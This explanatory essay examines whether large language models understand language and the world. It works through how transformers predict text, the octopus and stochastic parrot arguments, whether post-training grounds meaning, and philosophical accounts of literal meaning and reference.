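# Whether large language models understand language and the world

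## What is being asked, and of what kind of system?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to follow instructions, converse and reason. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer questions, write programs and prove theorems, but researchers disagree about whether they understand anything when they do. The dispute involves linguists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, who have different ideas of what understanding is and sometimes of what kind of system a language model is.

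### How a model predicts text

A neural network is a very large calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer of units. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and their values are set by training rather than by a programmer. Almost all current models use the transformer, a design from 2017.

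A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then swaps each number for a vector, a list of numbers it has learned for that token. At this stage the vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about baseball or caves.

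The following layers add context. The vector at each position in the text is the starting value of a shared internal state, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention layer calculates how relevant each available position is (in a model that generates text, the current one and those before it), converts these relevances into proportions that sum to one, and adds a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. Other layers then process each position separately. If "baseball" came earlier, the state at "bat" loses its association with animals. Because each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, a late layer can still use what an early one added.

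A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", a phrase of a type that linguists use because the nearest noun is singular while the subject is plural. Suppose that one number at each position marks plural nouns with +1, singular nouns with −1 and everything else with 0. An attention layer working at the last position gives "keys" a share of 0.8, "cabinet" 0.1 and the remaining words 0.1 between them. The mixture is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7, and the layer adds this value to a part of the state that later layers use to choose the verb. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn scores into probabilities, it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. With only three candidates, the result might be:

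| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 3 | 20.1 | 67% |
| were | 2 | 7.4 | 24% |
| is | 1 | 2.7 | 9% |

At each step, the model outputs only these probabilities. A separate procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It may always pick the most likely token or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after sharpening them (doubling all the scores in the table, for instance, raises "are" to 87%). The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with a single sample from it. With plain random drawing, the toy model above would write "The keys to the cabinet is" about one time in eleven, even though it gives the correct verb a much higher probability, so a single bad sentence is weak evidence of what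 a model has or has not learned.

### Pretraining, post-training and tools

During pretraining, developers run the model over text and computer code, often trillions of words. At every position, they compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the penalty is about 0.4 if the text continues with "are" and about 2.4 if it continues with "is". An algorithm then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Nobody labels the nouns or marks the true statements. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

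Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example instructions paired with good responses, then on human raters' comparisons of its answers. To produce a reasoning model, they also reward it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a removable filter on top. The weights stay fixed after training, so what a user types affects later answers only if it remains in the input or the product stores it and supplies it again.

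Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68. Both results are then part of its input when it produces 408. The text serves as working memory, much as paper does for a person. Current systems also use tools. Software around the model interprets some of its output as commands to search the web, run a program or change a file, and feeds the results back in. A system that repeats this loop many times is an agent. Many of the strongest models also convert images, audio or video into tokens and process them, so "trained only on text" no longer describes these models.

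Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose that every claim about understanding should fill in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T a target. S may be language models as a class, one trained model, or that model with a search engine or other resource. It may also be a larger system made up of several models, or of a model and the person guiding it. We can likewise ask whether a graduate understands logic when she has pencil and paper, or whether the scientific community understands consciousness, without expecting the answer to hold for each scientist alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also lists the unit of analysis among the points to settle before anyone credits an agent with a cognitive skill. If a model with a calculator multiplies two numbers correctly, that is a fact about the model and calculator together. Users of commercial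 products can be unable to tell which system is answering, because some products send different queries to different models without telling them.

### Three questions in one word

A question about understanding should specify what is to be understood as carefully as it specifies the system. For example, a person who reads "The bridge froze before the road did" understands the sentence if she knows that both froze and that the bridge froze first. She understands the situation if she can infer things the sentence doesn't state, such as that a driver might have good grip on the approach and lose it on the bridge. She understands why it happened if she knows that cold air reaches a bridge from below as well as from above, while the ground keeps the road warmer, and can work out what insulation under the bridge would have changed.

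A person can understand a sentence without understanding what it describes, or the reverse. A child may follow the sentence perfectly and have no idea why bridges freeze first, while an engineer who reads no English may know why they do but be unable to understand the sentence. Philosophers of explanation give special importance to the ability to say what would have happened otherwise. Chen and colleagues report the philosopher James Woodward's view that "seeing" how things are connected means answering questions about what would follow if things had been different.

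It is unclear whether understanding language can be fully separated from understanding the world. Someone with no notion of ice, bridges or cold could parse a sentence about them, but many people would hesitate to say that she understood it. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) write in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that, in humans, understanding language requires having the concepts it describes, beyond the statistical properties of its symbols. On that view, a failure to grasp situations or causes is also evidence against understanding the sentences. A narrower view of linguistic understanding would not count that failure, so the same test result can support different conclusions.

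### Performance and competence

Most of the evidence about models comes from tests, so cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence matters throughout. Performance is what a system does on a test, while competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal.

A model can do well on a test of understanding without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a system reads a short argument and picks which of two statements fits it. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When they altered the test so that these cues no longer worked, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. A model may also do well because its training text included the test questions or similar ones.

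The opposite error is just as possible. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that base models appear unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked directly. Yet researchers can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the probabilities the same models assign to the words. A tester who only asked the models would conclude that they had not learned the distinction. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore treat both success and failure as evidence that further findings could overturn, and recommend new test items, close controls and a study of the mechanism behind the performance.

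How much a mechanism should count toward understanding is open to argument. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and scores 83% on a test. The other uses Newton's formula, ignores air resistance and scores 76%. Anyone who thinks understanding consists of scoring well on tests will prefer the table, but those who treat scores as a sign of something further may prefer the formula, because it also gives answers for times that nobody measured.

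### How researchers look inside a model

Researchers can record every number in a running model, which is far more detail than any brain scanner can capture of a brain. It is difficult to work out what those numbers do. Most of the evidence comes from three families of methods.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read specific information from a model's internal activity. The researcher collects the activity for many inputs, labels each input with the property of interest, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Bürger and colleagues in which a probe on the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a set of clear cases. This shows that the activity differs in a regular way between true and false statements, but not that the model uses the difference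 when it produces an answer. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model determines truth in its early and middle layers, but a probe alone cannot show this.

Interventions supply that help: researchers deliberately change the model's internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. If a model chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because its state marks the subject as plural, then removing that mark should make the model worse at choosing the verb. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number in a 2022 experiment, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information. An intervention can mislead if it damages more than its target or puts the model into a state that no real text would produce, so good experiments also check that unrelated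 abilities survive.

The third approach tries to recover whole procedures. Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the units of the much smaller GPT-2. According to Keller and Eisenmann, this produced good explanations for more than a thousand units, but not for the great majority. Researchers now look instead for features, which are patterns of activity across many units that each correspond to one recognisable concept, and trace how features affect one another as the model produces an answer. A set of parts that together carry out a procedure is called a circuit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers traced two steps, first activity for Texas, which the question never mentioned, and then a path from Texas to Austin. The method requires a lot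 of labelling by hand and works only for some prompts, because many features are hard to interpret.

### How divided researchers are

In May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, at least weakly. The published percentages cover only the 327 respondents who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, though accounts of the survey often apply the 51% to all 480 people who completed it.

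The statement was about what a model could do in principle, not about any model of the time. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Agreement rose to 67% for models with access to images or other data besides text, but only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. In the United States, 61% agreed with the statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, so a more representative sample might well have leaned towards disagreement.

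A later survey points the other way, though less firmly than it first appears to. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), gave 303 researchers from several disciplines a list of possible criteria of intelligence and asked which ones current systems lacked. Only 36% ticked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change since 2022. But respondents who left a criterion unticked did not necessarily think current systems met it, since 47% did not mark embodiment as missing from systems such as ChatGPT, which plainly have no bodies. Only 29% of respondents called current systems intelligent.

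Several positions lie behind such figures. Emily Bender and her co-authors hold that a model trained on text learns the form of language and not its meaning. In 2021 they coined "stochastic parrot" for a system that joins linguistic forms by probability without reference to meaning. Goddu and colleagues, whose view is summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), deny that current models have genuine beliefs or any grounded grasp of meaning and truth. *Large language models have learned to use language* takes the position in its title and argues that accepting it will benefit the study of language. Another group, quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, thinks that meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another and that models probably capture important parts of it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use evidence from inside the models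 to argue that they meet key demands of several philosophical theories of representation. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves raise the possibility that models have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Chen and colleagues leave room for several senses of "understanding", and a system may satisfy some of them but not others.

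## Does the "stochastic parrot" argument succeed?

The "stochastic parrot" argument draws on two papers that readers often confuse. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn what the text means ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding). Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Mitchell who wrote with Krakauer) coined the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which describes what lies behind the text that models produce, as part of a wider case against building ever larger models. Since the first paper is about what can be learned from text and the second is about the text models produce, either could be wrong while the other is right.

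### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intention that a speaker can use e to convey. A hearer who understands e recovers i. The intention concerns something outside language. If Ana says "It's cold in here" because she wants Ben to shut the window, then to understand her he has to grasp the cold, the window and what she wants from him.

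*To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 blog post about the debate, explains that Bender and Koller place conventional meaning between form and intention. Conventional meaning is the meaning an expression keeps across all its uses. Ana's sentence keeps its conventional meaning when she says it to praise a wine cellar. But conventional meaning also has to connect with something outside the language, such as objects or sensory experience, before anyone can use it to talk about the world.

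In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A learner can learn a relation only from evidence about both of the things it relates.
3. Text by itself gives evidence about forms only.
4. So a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.
5. Large language models learn only from text.
6. So large language models cannot learn meaning.

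Bender and Koller present step 4 as true a priori, which means that no experiment is needed to establish it and that a better learner or more text would make no difference. Step 5 is a factual claim about particular systems, and it can become false when developers change their training methods.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after reading enough messages it can predict how B will reply to A. Eventually O gets lonely, cuts B off and starts answering A in B's place.

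Small talk goes well, because O has seen plenty of it. Then A builds a catapult for coconuts, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. O has no experience of coconuts or catapults and cannot work out how the device would behave. It can still send vague praise like B's, which may satisfy A. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to defend herself. Vague praise won't help her now, and Bender and Koller think O would have nothing better to offer.

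When A accepts the praise for the catapult, she supplies the meaning of that praise herself. *To Dissect an Octopus* quotes Bender's explanation that people who know a language cannot perceive its forms without also perceiving meaning. Researchers call the tendency to attribute understanding to a program the ELIZA effect, after a simple 1966 chat program whose users thought it understood them. So A's impression that she is talking to someone who understands is poor evidence of understanding.

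Many of the story's first critics asked whether O would fail. They suggested that B might never have heard of bears either, and that people give vague answers too. Bender replied that the story is meant to show what is missing from O's input, whether or not O fools A. The argument differs from John Searle's Chinese room, which concerns a machine whose behaviour matches a person's perfectly, because Bender and Koller predict that a learner of form alone would fail some sufficiently sensitive test. Koller added that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose such a learner.

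That prediction is hard to refute, because a defender can respond to any success by saying that the test was not sensitive enough. Sometimes the defender is right. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can use common sense to decide what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose the test, what she would conclude if a statistical system passed. She answered that it would then not be the test they had thought it was. Systems later scored over 90% while still failing other careful tests of understanding, so her caution was justified. But anyone who gives her answer after every success has decided in advance that no behaviour can count as evidence of understanding.

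### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller did make one prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, prompts such as "Three plus five equals" and found that it mostly answered wrongly or not at all. They wrote that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that only learns to predict text.

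OpenAI released GPT-3 the same year. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried Bender and Koller's prompts on it, and it got the arithmetic right. GPT-3 was then a base model with no training on human preferences, so the result counts against their prediction as they meant it. Today's models are far better at mathematics, but they have had other kinds of training, so their success doesn't count against the prediction in the same way.

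The failed prediction shows that the inference from "has learned only from form" to "cannot do this task" was unreliable. It does not show that GPT-3 understood addition, because sums this small occur often in ordinary text and the model could have memorised them. A defender of the argument can respond that completing a sum never required meaning, but then GPT-2's failure was not evidence for the argument.

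*To Dissect an Octopus* gives another reason for discounting GPT-2's failure. The octopus learns to predict B and then has to imitate B, whereas GPT-2 learned to continue web pages and then had to give correct answers. A likely continuation can be false. When Allyson Ettinger gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a", with a blank to fill, its top two suggestions were "robin" and "bird". BERT might have carried the relevant information about robins without using it here, because its training had rewarded it for guessing which word a writer had used, not for making a statement true.

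Branwen also got reasonable advice about the bear from GPT-3 after carefully adjusting the prompt. *To Dissect an Octopus* argues that the need for this adjustment partly supports Bender and Koller, since a helpful conversation partner would not require it. Current assistants don't require it either, so that part of the defence no longer holds. The rest still does, because a model can repeat familiar advice about bears without being able to work out what to do in a new emergency.

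### What "stochastic parrot" claims

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes language models as joining forms without reference to meaning. It also argues that the text they generate is not grounded in communicative intention, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine cannot share thoughts.

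Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through this passage line by line. He is sympathetic to it but points out that it invites an easy rebuttal, because much of the text on the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with readers. He answers that the data preserves the wording of those exchanges but not the intentions behind them. He also stresses that the passage describes what the generated text is based on, not everything in the system.

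Even on this sympathetic reading, some of the three denials are better supported than others. Whether a model can have intentions depends heavily on what an intention is. The denial of any world model is a claim about what happens inside a trained network. Researchers can investigate that claim, and the 2020 argument does not establish it. A system could lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still represent how things in some domain are related. Salvaggio himself allows that a language model may have a model of "its own world", formed from the way people talk. He finds the denial about readers the hardest to accept, because companies put great effort into fitting a model's text to an imagined reader.

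Bender has also made broader claims than the paper did. In lecture slides titled *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024), she wrote that the only thing a model "learns" is which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told the audience that correct output is correct "just by chance" and compared a model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that answers questions at random. Taken literally, this is false, because models can multiply three-digit numbers correctly time after time, which a toy that answers at random could not do. She may have meant that nothing in the process favors true answers over false ones. That fairly describes pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting common falsehoods as readily as common truths, but not a model whose developers have also rewarded it for correct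 answers.

Mitchell returned to the phrase in March 2026 with "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot", and Bender did so in May with "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions". The original definition covers language models, a much narrower category than the "AI" in Mitchell's title. For example, it does not describe a whole agent.

### What text reveals about the world

Bender and Koller's argument belongs to an older family of arguments. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more words that need definitions, and would never reach the things the words are about. Millière and Buckner observe that a model trained only on text appears to be in the same position. It learns which symbols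 go with which others, but seemingly nothing connects them to the world.

On Harnad's account, only some words have to be learned through contact with the world. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a description. The difficulty for a text-only learner is that it starts without the ability to recognise either.

Still, step 3 of the argument, that text gives evidence only about forms, is too strong. What people write depends partly on how things are. They write that ice melted and glass broke, and seldom that glass melted and ice broke, because of how ice and glass behave. Text is therefore evidence about the world in roughly the way that tree rings are evidence about past rainfall. Millière and Buckner accept that a model arguably has an indirect causal link to the world through its training text, which people produced while dealing with the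 world.

Text is skewed evidence about the world because writers leave out what everyone knows. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that the phrase "pigs fly" may well be more common than "pigs walk", and that people mention black sheep more than their numbers would suggest. A learner would have to discover this bias and correct for it, which is conceivable because the same text also describes how animals move and why the phrase about flying pigs is a joke. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a large model has textbooks, manuals and millions of accounts of the same kinds of event. This is much better evidence, but it is still indirect. A model has to learn from it without first knowing what the text describes, unlike a scientist who infers rainfall from tree rings and already knows what rain is.

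Step 1 is also open to dispute. Knowing what "north of" means includes knowing that if Oslo is north of Rome, then Rome is south of Oslo, and text is full of such connections. Some philosophers think a concept's meaning lies mainly in these relations. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although it refers to nothing in the world. If relations among words make up even part of meaning, a text-only learner can learn that part. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning rules this out, so their conclusion follows partly from that definition rather than from any discovery about models.

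### Two worlds, one text

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to show that even perfect knowledge of the patterns in a text would not determine its meaning. He represents a community's understanding of the world as a set K of N concepts and its vocabulary as a set W of N words. A mapping L gives each concept exactly one word. How people talk determines a table P, which lists the probability of each word after each possible context. Human speakers learn all four. A language model receives W in advance and learns P, but according to Nissani it learns neither K nor L.

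Now suppose a second community lives in a world so different that it shares no concepts with the first. Its set of concepts, K′, could also have N members, and its table P′ could be almost identical to P. Since the choice of words is arbitrary, it could also use the same vocabulary. The two communities would then produce indistinguishable text about entirely different things. A model trained on this text has no basis for linking a given word to a concept in K rather than one in K′. Nissani concludes that the model's words are not connected to any concepts and so have no meaning.

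Text alone does leave the meaning of a few words ambiguous. A perfect mirror image of our world would produce the same books as ours, so a learner could not work out from reading alone which side "left" names. This ambiguity exists only because a mirror preserves every other relation. If we exchange "hot" and "cold" instead, the books no longer match, because people write that fire is hot and ice is cold. To restore the match, we would have to exchange fire and ice as well, then burning and freezing, then summer and winter, and we would soon reach facts that have no counterpart.

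Nissani needs a second world to be possible, one that matches ours in every relation people ever mention but shares none of our concepts. He supports this with the maxim that whatever exists is possible. Since we have one set of concepts with these probabilities, the maxim shows that one such set is possible, but not that a second, completely different set is. Even if such a world did exist, a model that had learned the structure common to both worlds would have learned something true about each.

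He also assumes that a model which learns P acquires no concepts, but whether learning P leads a network to form something like concepts is disputed. A learner's inability to work out what a word refers to also doesn't show that the word refers to nothing. The text came from our world, and philosophers who think that reference depends on causal history would say that this settles what its words refer to. The argument is strongest as a warning about text-only training, because text conveys how things are related much better than it conveys which things they are. A photograph would usually show which of two very different worlds a text was about, and many current models learn from photographs.

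### Does post-training add more than form?

Step 5, that large language models learn only from text, was true of GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, but it is false of models that also learn from images and sound. It is harder to judge whether the step holds for a model whose later training consists of text plus ratings or test results.

If A marked each piece of advice as good or bad after trying it, the marks would be as simple as any other signal on the cable. But they would depend on whether the catapult had actually thrown the coconut, which is the kind of information the octopus lacked before. Training on checkable tasks has a similar effect. In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model reads large amounts of Java code, never sees what any of the programs do, and then has to predict their output. Developers supply that missing information when they train a model by running its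 programs and rewarding the ones that work.

Salvaggio doubts that this sort of information changes much. A chatbot with access to live railway data can confirm that a train has left, but the train's position still reaches it as text, and it responds with more text. He is right that the timetable cannot teach a system what a train is. However, a signal's arrival as symbols does not settle what it carries information about. Everything a person sees reaches the brain as nerve impulses, and those impulses still carry information about the objects seen.

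Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give the most developed argument that post-training can ground a model, and Millière and Buckner summarise it. The argument relies on a theory of representation in which an internal state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, a function it gets from a history of selection. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is why hearts persisted. Training is also a selection process, since it strengthens the internal states that lead to rewarded output.

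Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so it seems at first to give the model's states functions that concern only text. Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can also give them functions that concern the world, because raters prefer factually accurate answers. For example, pretraining rewards a model for predicting the myth that people use only 10% of their brains wherever writers repeat it. If raters then mark the myth as false, the model is rewarded for keeping track of what is true of brains. States that survive this training because they help the model get the facts right have the function of carrying information about the world. On this account, a model can have such states without a body or a camera, and a camera would not be enough without the right training history.

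The argument depends on two facts about training that can vary between models. The first is what raters actually reward. People often cannot check an answer, so they choose the one that sounds right, and training may then select states for their ability to persuade. A computer that checks proofs or runs programs is much less likely to reward a wrong answer, but its checks concern numbers and software and provide no link to bears or coconuts.

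The second is whether post-training selects among a model's internal states at all. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) thinks that it mostly adjusts the output and leaves the internal representations largely as they were. He notes that earlier GPT models had similar language abilities before developers introduced such training, and he cites Mollo and Millière for the contrary view. His evidence does not refute theirs, because a state can gain a new function without changing much, as feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. But if Schüle is right, accuracy may have played little part in why the states are there. He was writing about methods for making a model's output follow guidelines, however, and developers now train reasoning models much more heavily on problems with checkable answers. Researchers could look for states that track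 whether a statement is true when the truth conflicts with what people usually write, and test whether post-training makes a model rely on them more.

### The version that survives

Bender and Koller's conclusion no longer holds for large language models in general, because it rests on an outdated description of how they are trained. Their conclusion about text-only learners follows in full only if one accepts their definition of meaning. Without that definition, the argument supports a weaker conclusion. A learner can get a great deal from text about how things are related, but it needs something else, such as a causal history, a sensor or feedback from the world, to connect its words with particular things. This applies to base models that learn from text alone. Whether it still applies to a given assistant depends on what its later training rewarded and what that training changed inside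 it.

The part of the parrot claim that has held up best is that fluent text is not, on its own, evidence of an intention to communicate or of any contact with the things it describes, because readers find meaning in familiar words whatever produced them. The octopus's praise for the catapult would have read the same if B had built one himself and then sent the same message.

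## Do a model's words mean anything, and does the model say anything with them?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where the mathematician Giuseppe Peano came from, and it writes "Peano was born in Italy". Whatever a model can learn from text, this sentence raises three questions. Do the words have a literal meaning? Does the name "Peano" refer to a particular man? And does the model perform a speech act, which is an act done by saying something, such as asserting, promising or asking?

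Words can have meaning even when the speaker asserts nothing with them. An actor who speaks the line on stage uses ordinary English words and a name that refers to Peano, but he asserts nothing. Words can also be meaningful when the person who produces them does not understand them. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, imagines repeating the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means the dog barks. So evidence that a model's sentences are meaningful is not by itself evidence that the model understands them.

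### Literal meaning

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models cannot have suitable intentions and beliefs.
3. So the words that language models produce have no literal meaning.

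Peano's birthplace shows why the first premise is attractive. He was born in 1858, three years before there was an Italian state, so the sentence is true if "Italy" means the present territory and false if it means the state. When a person writes it, what she had in mind seems to settle which meaning applies. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita thinks she sees an animal stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention, not the most reasonable interpretation, fixes what "bat" means here.

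They extend this to every word, because marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and could belong to any number of languages. In Canada "boot" means footwear, while in Britain it can also mean a car's luggage space, so a speaker has to intend a particular set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious. If Sita has two concepts for the word "bat", she means whichever one leads her to say it.

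Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing to how models work. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector in both senses. Training rewards models for predicting tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about trains and stations, whereas a model, they argue, has stored only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

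The point about vectors is true only of a model's first step, before its layers add context. Those layers then produce a state that separates the two senses of "bat". If that state leads the model to write one continuation rather than another, it looks much like an unconscious intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it. They could reply that the state tracks patterns in text and has nothing to do with bats. But then the second premise depends on what a model's internal states represent, which nobody can determine from how a program splits up text. Even Goldstein and Levinstein, who think that models represent the world, leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and intentions would require.

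Green disputes the first premise. He distinguishes linguistic meaning, which words have by convention, from speaker meaning, which is what someone tries to convey with them. J. L. Austin called merely uttering words as part of a language a phatic act. In Green's view, anyone who utters a sentence with sensitivity to its grammar performs a phatic act, and the words keep their linguistic meaning. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of a sentence does not qualify, because grammar played no part in its arrangement. Grammar affects what models write, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings.

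Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that phatic acts need intentions too. A speaker who coughs and happens to make a noise like "go" has not uttered the word, however good her grammar is. But the cough resembles English by accident, while a model's output resembles English because developers trained the model on English. The example therefore shows that words need the right sort of origin, but not that only an intention can provide it.

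Anyone who holds that the outputs are meaningless has to explain why they seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote them. Someone who sees an English sentence in an ant's trail in the sand will read it the same way, while agreeing that the trail means nothing. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and think attributing it is often useful, since the reading that makes the output relevant and informative usually leads to true beliefs. On their view, a model's output "Peano was born in Spain" would be no more false than the sentence about Italy, only less useful to a reader who pretends this. Many people will find that harder to accept than the idea that words can keep their meaning without a speaker's intention.

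Another reply is that a model defers to human usage, as people sometimes do. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and passes it on without knowing which sense of "bat" was meant, her word means whatever the first speaker meant by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this but hold that a speaker must intend to defer, if only implicitly. Someone who learns the name "Peano" from a web page and later gives it to her pet aardvark has two concepts for one name, and the concept behind her words determines which Peano she is talking about. They say a model has no such concepts and so cannot defer.

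### Reference and causal chains

The aardvark example comes from Saul Kripke, whose theory of names underlies the idea of deference. Many earlier philosophers held that a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Kripke proposed that it refers through a causal chain instead. Someone gives a person a name, typically by pointing at them as a baby, and others pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker at the far end of the chain can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

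Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to models with the example of a logic student called Luke. All Luke has read about Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but Kurt Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. General words can work similarly. A speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches still refers to beeches with "beech", because other people in her community have used the word for those trees and experts can identify them. So a speaker can refer to a thing without contact with it or accurate knowledge of it.

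A model's lack of contact with Peano therefore does not prevent its word "Peano" from referring to him. The model learned from text whose words have histories, and the history of "Peano" leads back to the man whether or not the model can trace it. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, and they do not claim to have settled whether it does. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he wrote "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would take him to mean Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world does not prevent reference, but it does not show that a model can join the community, because Izzy also has a human mind and wants to get out of the chamber.

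Kripke added a condition that models may not meet. Someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to her aardvark, she starts a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this intention must be minimal, because young children refer successfully without thinking about linguistic communities. They leave open whether models can have even this minimal intention.

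Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models cannot intend to use a name as earlier speakers did, and tries to show that this doesn't matter. In his view, people need that intention only when they first add a name to their vocabulary. After that, it is enough that they have no conflicting intention. Even at the first stage, the intention is needed only to ensure that later use continues earlier use, and something else could ensure that. People are free to start calling an aardvark Napoleon, and only their intentions stop them. Developers design models to continue the usage in the training text, which secures the same continuity.

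Green argues that models do not use words in "just the same way" as people, because a model cannot see a red ball and describe it. Koch replies that he means only that models continue a practice of naming. Kripke's theory never required speakers to recognise the things they name.

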